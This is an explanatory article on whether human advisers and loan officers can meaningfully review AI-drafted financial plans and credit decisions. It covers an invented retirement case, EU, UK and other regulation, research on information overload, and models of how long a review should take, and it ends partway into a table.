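# Information overload and human review of AI-generated financial recommendations

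## What an AI financial recommendation contains and who checks it

Financial firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft portfolios, retirement plans and loan decisions, and they often ask a human professional to check each draft for mistakes and approve it before it affects the client's money. A model can draw on years of bank and brokerage records and run millions of calculations to produce one page of advice, but the professional has time to examine only a small part of that material. Specialists disagree about how much this review protects the client.

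A recommendation is a proposed financial action for a particular client, such as a portfolio, a withdrawal plan or a loan decision. The reviewer is the professional who must accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. The reviewer is usually a financial adviser for investments and retirement plans, and a loan officer for credit.

### From the client's records to the client

A recommendation begins with data about the client. For retirement plans, PortfolioPilot's *What assumptions and inputs go into Retirement Planning and Monte Carlo simulations?*, a help page for an automated planning service, lists current age, retirement age, life expectancy, the age at which Social Security payments begin, savings, the portfolio, taxes and the client's preferences. This information comes from documents, a questionnaire and conversation. A model turns the data into a proposal. The reviewer reads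 the proposal, may change it, and takes it to the client, who accepts or rejects it. Printz (2026), in *Money machines*, advises investors to find out who reviews AI recommendations and who is accountable for the final decision.

Several kinds of model can produce the recommendation, and the oldest is rule-based robo-advice. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes a process in which the client fills in a questionnaire about goals, time horizon and risk tolerance, and the program builds a portfolio from a standard formula that trades expected return against risk, then rebalances it as markets move. The same answers produce the same portfolio, so a firm can check the rule once and apply it to every client. *Robo Advisors as a Use Case of AI Systems* (Otioma and MacNeil) puts the assets in such services at about $2 trillion worldwide. Some services run without a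 human adviser, while in others a professional proposes the allocation or guides the client.

Statistical models estimate a quantity from past cases, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the likely swings in a portfolio's value. A fitting procedure, rather than a person, sets the model's weights from the data, and there may be too many weights for a person to read. Feng and colleagues call such models analytical AI and distinguish them from generative AI, which handles the communication.

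Language-model agents blur that division. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps and runs other programs along the way. In September 2026, Altruist (2026), a company that sells brokerage services and software to independent advisers, launched a planning agent on its Hazel platform that drafts a plan in minutes and covers six areas, including retirement, tax and insurance. According to Altruist, the language model works out what kind of plan the adviser wants, fetches the relevant client data, splits each goal into smaller tasks, sends those tasks to fixed calculation programs and assembles the results into a draft for the adviser. The company stresses that the calculation programs, never the language model, produce the figures. This guards against arithmetic errors but does less to prevent a wrong choice of data or calculation, because the language model still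 makes both choices.

Speed also changes when the review happens. Randall (2026), in *Altruist's Hazel builds AI agent to create financial plans in minutes*, reports that advisers can run the agent in a meeting with a client, trying different savings rates and spending levels without preparing a plan in advance. The client then sees the result at the same time as the adviser reviewing it.

### What advisers use in 2026

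Most American advisers now use AI, mainly for paperwork. Charles Schwab's *2026 RIA & AI Research Study* (2026) found that 63% of 533 independent advisers were using it in October 2025, chiefly for administration and client messages. Morningstar's *Retirement Plan Advisors and AI* surveyed 338 advisers to workplace retirement plans and found that about 72% use AI for meeting notes, at least as an experiment. Only about one in eight regularly use it to compare plan fees or to draft the documents that record how they met their duties to clients. Investment research falls in between, with 38% not using AI for it and 32% experimenting.

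Professional Paraplanner's *Advisers embrace AI to drive efficiency* reports that 57% of British advisers surveyed by Vanguard use AI beyond administrative tasks. However, the benefits those advisers describe include less note-writing and clearer records, which many people would consider administrative.

Advisor360°, a wealth-management software company, surveyed 300 advisers in September and October 2025. Only 3% relied on AI for the recommendation itself, and 14% used it to help identify investments, according to the company's release on Business Wire. In the full results, Advisor360°'s *2026 Connected Wealth Report* (2026), 93% wanted the final say over AI output, and 8% would let AI rebalance portfolios or trade without their review. These numbers are a year old and predate Hazel's planning agent. In May 2026, InvestmentNews' *For most advisors, AI turns from threat to competitive necessity*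 reported that 56% of advisers who use AI had become more efficient at drafting plans and proposals, though an adviser can use AI to draft a proposal without relying on it for the advice.

Few of the AI uses reported by financial firms in Europe involve the older kinds of system. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey by the European Union's securities regulator, counted 836 uses of AI, including 19 for portfolio optimisation and 2 for robo-advice. Those counts understate actual use because the regulator asked each firm for no more than three principal cases, according to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*, and because a firm may well not think of a questionnaire and a formula as AI.

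Software companies are trying to make AI-drafted plans routine. *FP Alpha adds AI agent for future tax scenario planning* (Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that models the tax effects of a house sale or a move to another state when an adviser asks. The Daily Upside's *LPL Wants AI to Read Financial Plans so Clients Don’t Have To* lists similar agents from several other companies and quotes an executive at an advisory firm who would rather have junior staff do this work so they learn the trade.

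### An invented retirement case

The following case is invented, but its parts are ordinary. A couple in their early sixties plan to retire next year and want to know how much they can spend. They have two retirement accounts, a taxable brokerage account and a joint bank account. The accounts contain 60 holdings and show 5,400 transactions over the past three years, or about 150 a month. Their adviser uses a planning agent, which reads the records, estimates the couple's spending at $80,000 a year and passes the figures to a simulation program. The program compares 20 strategies, which pair each of five mixes of shares and bonds with each of four rules for which account to draw on first.

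For every strategy the program simulates 5,000 possible futures of 360 months, or thirty years. It draws a random return for each month and updates the couple's portfolio:

next month's value = (this month's value − withdrawal) × (1 + monthly return)

Planners call this a Monte Carlo simulation. Testing 20 strategies in 5,000 futures of 360 months each produces 36 million simulated portfolio values. For each strategy, the program then counts the futures in which the money lasts the full thirty years. If the money lasts in 4,300 of the 5,000 futures under the best strategy, the draft that reaches the adviser recommends that strategy and reports an 86% probability of success.

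### Three things to check

Morningstar argues that firms need a process that records "who checked it, against what, and why the recommendation holds up". The adviser has to check that the inputs are right, check that the calculation is sound, and judge whether the result suits these two people. The "against what" is hard to specify because the information needed for one of these tasks is nearly useless for the others.

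Suppose the couple moved $45,000 from the bank account to the brokerage account two years ago and the agent recorded the transfer as spending. Averaged over three years of records, the error adds $15,000 a year, so the plan assumes they spend more than they do. The adviser could find the mistake by comparing the two account statements or by asking the couple whether they really spend $80,000 a year. Checking the 36 million values wouldn't help, because the program computed all of them from the wrong number. Other inputs can't be checked against a statement. Tolerance for risk usually comes from the client's answers to a questionnaire, and Otioma and MacNeil point out that, without a common standard, different services can profile the same person differently.

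Now suppose the inputs are right, but the program keeps the withdrawal at $80,000 for thirty years without raising it for inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, they roughly double over that period, and by the end $80,000 buys what about $38,000 buys today. The 86% is then much too optimistic, and no bank statement reveals the error. To find it, the reviewer needs the program's assumptions and a way to test them, such as a simple case with a known answer or a second program.

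Simulating more futures reduces random error but doesn't correct a wrong assumption. With 1,000 futures, chance alone moves a result of 86% by about two percentage points either way, and with 5,000 by about one.

Honestly designed programs can also produce different results. RightCapital's *Monte Carlo Scenario Generation*, a help page for a commercial planning program, explains that switching from geometric to arithmetic average returns raises the probability of success by a small to modest amount. Some of the program's screens use a straight-line projection at one average return instead of the simulation. RightCapital warns that the two methods can give very different results and tells advisers to look at both. A reviewer checking whether the calculation is sound therefore has to know which method produced the number.

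How often anyone must repeat this check depends on the tool's design. A firm can test a fixed calculator thoroughly and then use it for thousands of clients. According to The Daily Upside's *Altruist CEO Jason Wenk Talks AI After ‘Unusual’ Wall Street Selloff*, Altruist's earlier tax agent writes unique code for each client. A clean test on one client's code is therefore weaker evidence that the next client's code is correct.

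The last task concerns suitability, the legal requirement that investment advice fit the client's goals, finances, knowledge and tolerance for risk. The European Union's version, which Otioma and MacNeil set out, requires a firm to learn about the client's knowledge, experience and financial situation, including their ability to bear losses, before it recommends anything. For the invented couple, an 86% chance of success means that the money runs out in about one future in seven. Whether they can live with that depends on whether they would cut their spending in a bad decade or sell the house, and whether the husband, who sold all his shares in the last crash, would do it again. They may also have half promised their daughter a deposit on a flat. Little of this is in the 5,400 transactions, so the adviser learns it by talking to them.

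Humans have a mixed record on judging suitability. Feng and colleagues cite research on Canadian households in which the adviser's own characteristics explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' risk tolerance, age or investment horizon did.

### What the reviewer sees, and how a review goes wrong

The workings are whatever data, weights, rules, calculations or written reasoning the firm or vendor discloses about how a model reached its output. For the couple, full workings would include the transactions, the return assumptions, all 36 million values and any notes the agent wrote. An explanation is a selection or summary of the workings, prepared for a human reader. It might be a page that gives the 86% and the two or three facts that affect it most. Such a page is readable because it leaves out nearly everything else, and it could easily fail to mention that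 the inflation adjustment is missing.

More disclosure can make decisions worse by causing information overload, which occurs when a person has more information than they can process in the time they have. This depends on the person, the task and the deadline. A file that overloads an adviser with ten minutes before a meeting might be manageable for an auditor with a week.

An override occurs when a reviewer departs from the recommendation. It helps the couple if the adviser spots the $45,000 transfer and has the plan redone, but it may well harm them if the adviser moves them into cash because of a gloomy news story. Over-reliance is the opposite failure, in which the reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation because the system made it. Counting overrides therefore does not measure the quality of review. A low rate could mean that the model is good or that reviewers have stopped checking its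 recommendations, and no one can tell which without knowing how often the model was wrong.

### Why much of the evidence comes from lending

A lender that makes thousands of similar loans can compare default rates when officers followed the model with default rates when they overrode it. Borrowers repay or default, often within a few years, so the results are known fairly soon. A major limitation is that nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the default figures don't show mistaken refusals. Lenders still have a far better record of outcomes than is available for financial advice.

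The couple will live through only one future, not 5,000. A good plan may fail if markets fall sharply in their first five years, and a careless one may succeed if markets soar. Suppose one planning method produces plans that last in 85% of cases and another in 80%. A researcher would need to follow about 900 couples on each method for thirty years to meet the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level). Even that study would measure only whether the money lasted, so it would count a couple as a success even if they had spent far less in retirement than they could have.

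Researchers who study advice therefore need substitutes for the outcome, such as whether a reviewer finds an error planted in a plan. Lending studies can partly make up for the missing outcomes. Loan officers, like advisers, have limited time to question a model's output, so evidence on whether loan officers notice a bad prediction, or improve on a good one, probably applies to checks on inputs and calculation. It applies less well to checks on suitability, because a loan officer mostly predicts a single event for the lender, while the adviser has to weigh several of the couple's goals, some of which the two may not have agreed on yet.

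## The case for relying on a professional's review

Goals that a couple haven't agreed on yet are a good reason to have a person review the planning agent's recommendations before the client sees them. Bank records and account balances are hard information, meaning someone has recorded them as data. Soft information is what a person learns from conversation and context, such as a deposit the couple have half promised their daughter. The agent receives soft information only if someone writes it down, and the adviser may not realise which parts matter until they see what the plan proposes.

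The adviser can use this knowledge of the couple without redoing the calculation. Suppose the recommended strategy keeps 80% of their savings in shares. An adviser who remembers how the husband reacted to the last crash can see that he might sell in the next one, without opening any of the 36 million simulated values. The plan could fail even if all those values are correct, because the simulation assumes that he keeps his shares. Judging whether the plan suits the couple takes a few facts about them, so the size of the file matters much less than it does for checking the inputs or the calculation.

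The adviser can also refuse to approve a bad plan before the meeting, which delays the couple by a few days. If they follow the plan, a court or an ombudsman may award them compensation years later, but by then they will have left their jobs and may struggle to find new ones.

Professional review also provides accountability, because an adviser can lose clients, income or a licence over bad advice, and the client has someone to question. In *The Mills Review*, a study for the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) argues that holding individuals responsible could restrain firms that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of growing fast. Advisor360°'s survey found that advisers also favour professional review, although they would probably want to keep the most important part of their job in any case.

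The case for relying on a professional's review is much stronger for suitability than for the other checks, because talking with the client would not reveal an error such as a missing inflation adjustment. The case also assumes that advisers act on what they learn about clients, but the Canadian research that Feng and colleagues cite suggests that many follow their own habits instead.

### What European law requires

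Under Article 54 of the regulation that supplements MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, a firm that gives advice wholly or partly through an automated system remains responsible for assessing whether the advice suits the client. Britain kept the provision after leaving the EU, and Better Regulation's *Article 54 Assessment of suitability and suitability reports* reproduces the British wording. EIOPA's *Automated advice*, a page from the EU insurance regulator's rulebook, sets out a matching duty for insurers and insurance brokers when they advise on insurance-based investments. These rules establish who is responsible for bad advice, but they don't require a human to approve each recommendation, and a service that runs without an adviser can comply.

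ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) explains how the MiFID II duties apply to AI. A firm's management body is responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA expects firms to control staff use of public chatbots, including those that senior management doesn't know about. Firms should check that the information going into an AI system is accurate, check the results "sufficiently" often afterwards, and test the algorithms under extreme market conditions. They should keep records of the data, the algorithms and any changes to them.

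ESMA names over-reliance as a risk for both firms and clients, but it doesn't tell firms to have an adviser sign each recommendation. It also sets no review time, workload or rate at which reviewers should catch errors. The amount of testing should match the scale, complexity and risk of the system, so the firm makes the first judgement about how much is enough.

Data-protection law comes closer to giving people a right to human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give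 their view and contest the decision.

The standard example of a decision covered by Article 22 is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Investment advice fits less well because the client makes the final decision, though a service that trades without asking the client comes closer.

Token human review doesn't satisfy Article 22. According to the European data-protection authorities' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. Article 22 may therefore still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score. However, the test concerns how much influence the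 human has, and an officer could have plenty and still miss most of the model's mistakes.

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duty of the four. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable the overseer to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

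These duties are meant to make good oversight possible. A supplier could provide a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and the bank that buys the system could still give its loan officers three minutes per case. A separate article of the Act requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but it doesn't specify how much time to give them. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act, with its focus on suppliers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Workload is surely part of that context.

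Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers were evidently willing to specify how a review should work when they thought the stakes justified it, but they set no equivalent requirement for loans.

### Why the high-risk list covers credit but not advice

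Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The Act lists systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not systems that recommend investments. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain that the difference depends on whether a private service is essential, meaning that people need it to take a full part in society or to improve their standard of living. Mortgages, ordinary loans and bank accounts qualify, but buying shares and other securities, margin trading, complex financial instruments, premium credit cards and loans for holidays do not. The Commission also gives the example of a system that assesses whether a product suits a customer, which falls outside the credit category as long as it plays no part in judging whether that customer can repay a loan.

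This makes sense if the main danger is exclusion. Someone who can't get a mortgage may be unable to buy a home, whereas someone who can't buy one fund can usually buy another. But a financial adviser's clients are harmed mainly by accepting something unsuitable, and seldom by a refusal. A withdrawal plan that exhausts a couple's savings by the age of 80 can do more damage than a refused loan for a washing machine.

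The draft guidelines partly recognise this. They extend the Act's separate entry for life and health insurance to personal pension products, because these products affect people's livelihood in old age. However, that entry covers assessing a customer's risk and setting prices, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that advises a couple on how to spend their savings. The Commission also excludes insurance-based investments from the entry.

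A firm can't take an AI system off the high-risk list by adding a human reviewer. In the Commission's view, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and human involvement doesn't change that purpose. A person's involvement can help show that the AI does only narrow or preparatory work, which can exempt it, but this exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. A bank that has a loan officer sign off on every credit score still has a high-risk system, and the officer's oversight is one of the conditions for using it.

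Those conditions don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for credit assessment and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Article 14 therefore binds no lender until December 2027, and even then it won't cover most investment advice.

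### The proposal for a MiFID III

In *Why Europe Needs a ‘MiFID III’ for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ghetti, Novelli and colleagues regard the treatment of investment advice as a serious gap. They point out that a bank bears part of the loss when a loan goes wrong, while an investment firm's client bears the loss on a bad investment. MiFID II sets outcomes that the firm must achieve but has no binding rules on how to design an AI model, manage its data or trace its outputs. ESMA's guidance covers some of these matters but isn't enforceable, and MiFID II doesn't apply to the software developers.

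Ghetti and colleagues would revise MiFID II and turn ESMA's guidance into binding requirements for governance, testing, traceability and the oversight of suitability assessments. They reject the alternative of adding investment services to the AI Act's high-risk list, which they consider too blunt because the Act already fits awkwardly with banking and financial law.

The gap is somewhat narrower than this suggests. The suitability duty is binding, so a firm that ignores ESMA's guidance and gives unsuitable advice has still broken the law. But Europe lacks an enforceable duty to test the system before anyone suffers a loss, which matters a great deal in retirement planning, where a loss may take decades to appear. A MiFID III would help, but it would not by itself show whether advisers catch mistakes, since the proposal's own summary includes no standard for the review.

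### What other regulators expect

Hong Kong has one of the clearest requirements for a human check on individual outputs. In November 2024, its Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on generative AI language models that treats investment recommendations as a high-risk use. A licensed firm must have a person review the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. The firm must also validate the model and test whether rewording a prompt changes the answer. The human review could catch an invented fund or a wrong fee, but a plan can pass it and still be unsuitable, so the firm's ordinary suitability duty has to cover that risk.

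Canada's securities regulators take a broader approach. In a December 2024 staff notice, they say they expect firms to keep human oversight of their AI systems, and firms remain responsible for deciding whether an investment suits the client. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, lists AI agents that act without human validation and approval as a risk in its 2026 oversight report. It suggests that firms consider where a human should be in the loop, but the report creates no new legal requirements.

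From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires organisations to state in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty also applies when a person makes the final decision but a program does something substantially and directly related to it. As with Europe's high-risk list, adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the obligation. Customers may learn that a program was involved, but the policy needn't describe how carefully anyone checked its work.

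None of these regulators sets a minimum time for a review, a maximum number of reviews per day or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. They have reasonable grounds for avoiding the first two. A plan for a client with one pension takes less time to review than a plan for a couple with 60 holdings, and a ten-minute minimum would mostly lead advisers to keep files open longer, not to review them more carefully. Regulators have less reason to avoid a measured detection rate, because a firm can choose its own staffing and methods and still find out how well they work.

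### The Mills Review

The most thorough official discussion of the problem is Sheldon Mills's British review, published in July 2026 after he received 140 written submissions. Mills warns that human oversight can weaken if reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. He says firms will need to do more than state that a person remains "in the loop". They will need to specify what that person should do, what information they receive and when they can intervene, and decide how to record challenges and refer them to someone more senior.

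Mills describes five roles that people can play as AI takes on more of the work. They range from the operator, who uses AI as a tool, to the observer, who monitors a system acting within preset limits. An adviser who directs an AI's comparison of products and signs off its recommendation has the middle role, which Mills calls the consultant. The next role is the approver, who authorises actions that the AI has prepared.

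The distinction matters because of the Senior Managers Regime, under which British financial firms must make a named executive responsible for each important area of the business. That executive must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules. Mills concludes that the regime works well up to the consultant role, is harder to apply to approvers and is hardest to apply to observers, because firms will struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. Drawing on philosophical work on "responsibility gaps", he warns that a regulator might be unable to identify who was in fact responsible for an outcome.

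The invented couple's adviser could act as a consultant, by questioning the $80,000 spending figure and asking the agent for alternatives, or as an approver, by opening the finished plan five minutes before the meeting and clicking to accept it. The firm's procedures might describe both reviews in the same words.

No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change, though many wanted guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. He recommends that the FCA clarify how the regime applies and expect stronger evidence of firms' controls, including continued testing once a system is in use. He leaves review times, workloads and detection rates for firms to work out. The FCA responded that relying on its existing rules had been critical to keeping pace with AI. The law firm A&O Shearman, in its summary *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected the regulator to publish examples of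 good and poor practice later in 2026. Such examples could show what a competent review looks like without imposing one timetable on every firm.

### Could the adviser have found the error?

A signature shows that someone accepted responsibility, but it doesn't show how many mistakes that person would notice. Consider two invented firms that each produce 1,000 plans a year with the same agent, and suppose that 50 of the plans at each firm contain a serious mistake. An escaped error is a mistake that passes review and reaches the client. If reviewers catch a share *d* of the mistakes, then:

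escaped errors = 50 × (1 − *d*)

Advisers catch 60% of the mistakes at the first firm and 20% at the second, so 20 mistakes reach clients at the first firm and 40 at the second. Both firms have a named adviser on every plan and an override button on every screen. A regulator who inspected only the signatures would see no difference between the firms, although clients of the second face twice the risk.

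At least for compensation, accountability for an error need not depend on whether the adviser could have found it. If the couple run out of money because the program left out inflation, the law can make the firm pay, even though no adviser could have spotted the omission in a one-page draft, because the firm chose the program and earned a fee from the advice. Similarly, under Article 54, a firm can't defend an unsuitable recommendation by saying that software carried out the assessment.

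It would be unfair to discipline an adviser for missing an assumption that the program never displayed. Most professional standards avoid this by basing judgement on what a competent person would have done with the information available. "Reasonable steps" is one such standard, and it allows that a mistake may get through even when an executive has done everything sensible.

Accountability as a deterrent also depends on whether the reviewer can find the error. The couple's adviser, fearing the loss of a licence, may compare the two account statements and find the misrecorded $45,000 transfer. But that fear can't help the adviser find the missing inflation adjustment if the program doesn't disclose its assumptions. An adviser who faces punishment for undetectable errors will probably become more defensive, rejecting sound plans or adding paperwork to show that a review took place. The argument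 that a named person will take more care is therefore a good one only for errors that person can find.

### Responsibility for the whole process

Defenders of human review reasonably reply that the adviser doesn't need to find every error as long as the firm can. A clerk or a simple program could match transfers between the couple's accounts and find the $45,000. Before any adviser used the planning program, a technical team could run it on a case with a known answer and discover the missing inflation adjustment. The adviser could then spend the meeting discussing whether the couple can accept a one-in-seven chance of running out of money. Management would be accountable for whether these checks exist and work.

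Existing law is closer to this account than to the idea of one professional vouching for everything. MiFID II makes the firm responsible, ESMA places responsibility on the firm's management body, and the British regime assigns it to an executive who may never see an individual client's plan. The division of labour also suits what each person knows. Few advisers can test simulation software, but they are more likely than software testers to know that the husband panicked in the last crash.

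Dividing the work also creates a risk, because each party can assume that another has done the checking. The adviser trusts the vendor's tests, the vendor expects the adviser to confirm the inputs, and the compliance department sees that both have signed. With Altruist's planning agent, for instance, the calculation programs might pass every test while the language model gives one of them the wrong account. Making one executive responsible for the whole process, as the Senior Managers Regime does, is a sensible remedy, but that executive needs enough access to the vendor's system to find out what happened. Mills expects reliance on outside models to make this harder.

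The reply also weakens the case for requiring a human to approve every recommendation. Once responsibility rests with the process, the adviser's approval is one check among several, and a firm should be able to say which errors it catches that the others miss. It may catch many errors in suitability but almost none in the arithmetic. If so, the firm would protect clients better by paying for more testing than by asking advisers to sign for numbers they can't examine. An executive can't make that choice well without measuring how many mistakes advisers catch, for example by planting known errors in draft plans. None of these regulators specifically requires firms to measure this.

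## The case that there is too much to review

Critics of human review argue that advisers catch a much smaller share of mistakes when they have less time, and that AI reduces the time they have. An adviser who spends two days preparing a plan learns the client's records. If an agent drafts the plan in minutes, the adviser knows much less about it when the review begins, and the firm can ask the same adviser to approve many more drafts. Approval then becomes a formality even when advisers are conscientious, because nobody can examine forty plans properly in a day.

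### Attention as the scarce resource

The economist Herbert Simon made the basic argument in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon added that most of the burden falls on recipients, and he suggested that his friends include their reading time when working out the price of their newspaper. Planning agents create a similar imbalance, since another draft costs the firm very little to produce but may take the adviser an hour to read properly.

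In Simon's view, a computer or a new department relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. The invented couple's simulation does this by turning 36 million values into one percentage. An agent may do the opposite if it answers a question about retirement spending with a long draft that also covers tax and insurance. Simon also recalled his father's rule, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", which gives a person time to find the hole in an argument. An adviser who runs the agent during a client meeting loses that time.

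In 1967, the psychologists Schroder, Driver and Streufert described how the accuracy of decisions rises with the amount of information up to a point and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph. Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, reviewed 97 articles from accounting, marketing and other management fields, including work on investment analysis and bankruptcy prediction. They report that a heavy information load confuses people and makes it harder for them to set priorities and remember what they read earlier.

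The couple's adviser could be anywhere on this curve. The one-page draft doesn't show that the $45,000 transfer was misrecorded, but the two account statements for the month of the transfer do. The full list of 5,400 transactions would include the transfer too, but an adviser with ten minutes probably wouldn't get to it.

Overload depends on the time available, so a firm can overload an adviser by shortening the deadline, even if the amount of material stays the same. Eppler and Mengis add that unfamiliar or ambiguous material can contribute to overload, so 20 pages from a new agent may be harder to review than 20 pages in a format the adviser has used for years.

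Researchers have disputed the curve, although Eppler and Mengis consider it confirmed. That seems a little strong, because in some experiments accuracy fell steadily as information increased, without rising first. Chervany and Dickson found in 1974 that people who received more raw data made costlier production decisions but felt more confident about them. If advisers react the same way, they won't notice that they are overloaded. The critics' case depends only on the falling part of the curve, but this research doesn't show how many pages an adviser can handle in ten minutes.

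### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all 41 assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and that most of the evidence contradicts this.

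An agency adopts an algorithm because its predictions are better than the staff's, and then asks the same staff to check them. Green considers this harder than the original job. A loan officer needs to know about a borrower to predict whether they will default, but to check a model's prediction, the officer also needs some idea of what information the model used and where it tends to fail.

Green's examples include both over-reliance and harmful overrides. Police in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk-assessment tools, typically for the worse, for instance by detaining defendants the tool recommended releasing. However, staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors.

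Green also objects that human oversight makes a bad tool look safe and moves the blame to junior staff. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial match, the software vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

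That conclusion is too sweeping for financial advice. A planning agent may be working perfectly but have no information about the daughter's deposit, which the adviser can supply. Green doubts that people combine the two kinds of knowledge well, because experiments show that they give extra weight to what the algorithm emphasises. If a draft opens with an 86% probability of success, the meeting could easily focus on that percentage instead of the daughter. Still, Green's evidence comes mostly from people judging predictions about strangers, while an adviser may have known the couple for years. The argument is therefore more convincing for checking inputs and calculations than for judging suitability.

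Green accepts that better design could help, for example by having people reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But Green still argues that an agency should have to publish evidence that its planned oversight works, and obtain public approval, before it uses the algorithm. Private firms wouldn't seek public approval for their software, but they could meet the requirement for evidence, for instance by publishing a detection rate.

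### The European Data Protection Supervisor's analysis

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, shares many of these doubts but tries to fix human oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines organisations' assumptions about reviewers, for example that they have the authority to disagree, know what to do and are able to do it. The analysis doesn't interpret the law.

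This case draws on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. An organisation installs a computer because it does a job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working. The operator can't follow the calculations as they happen and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The task is less hopeless for a financial adviser than for someone supervising a factory, because most of a suitability check is judging whether a result is acceptable for a particular client. But a result of 86% looks acceptable whether or not the program has adjusted for inflation.

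Two of the EDPS's cases concern workload and targets. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Staff could change the category, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, from 2016 to 2019, employees were responsible for validating automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them. Telling those employees to be more careful would have helped little while the targets remained.

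The EDPS proposes that organisations treat a system as if it were operating on its own wherever reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. A firm that followed this advice couldn't use an adviser's signature as an excuse for inadequate testing. The EDPS also wants organisations to allow enough time for each kind of decision and to keep reviewers alert. To keep airport screeners alert, software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately shows them which ones they missed. Firms could do much the same by planting errors in draft plans.

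Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from the condition that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' total time. If it does, some items go unreviewed or all of them get a weaker review. The best evidence Naito cites concerns patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after certain promotions. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

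If the work keeps compounding, hiring more reviewers only postpones the problem. At 30% growth a year, doubling the staff postpones it by about 2.6 years.

### How long should a reviewer check?

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, provides a mathematical model of this decision. The model treats checking as a search. If a file contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is:

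chance of finding the error = 1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one, and exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. A reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error after κ minutes and a 95% chance after 3κ minutes. Each extra minute adds less to the chance than the one before. Lijo takes the formula from Bernard Koopman's 1946 US Navy report on search.

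Suppose a share *q* of files contain an error. An error that the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs *c* minutes of someone's time later. Averaged over many files, the cost of each file in minutes is:

cost = *V* + *qR* + *q*(*c* − *R*) × exp(−*V*/κ)

The first term is the checking time. The second charges every error the price of a repair, and the last adds the extra cost of the errors that the reviewer misses. One more minute of checking raises the first term by exactly one minute. It lowers the last term by *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ × exp(−*V*/κ) minutes, an amount that shrinks as *V* grows. The cost is lowest when that saving has fallen to one minute, which happens when exp(*V*/κ) = *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

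best checking time = κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

The quantity *q*† is the model error rate below which checking is not worthwhile, because the reviewer's time costs more than the errors do.

### Four files a day or forty

A hypothetical reviewer has 360 minutes a day for checking and needs 30 minutes on average to find an error. Errors occur in 5% of files. Repairing one takes an hour (*R* = 60), and an escaped error takes 100 hours to put right (*c* = 6,000), because someone has to rebuild the plan, deal with the complaint and compensate the client. Then *q*† is 30/5,940, or about 0.5%, and the best checking time is 30 × ln(9.9), or about 69 minutes.

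| Files per day | Minutes per file | Share of errors found | Escaped errors per 1,000 files | Average cost per file (minutes) |
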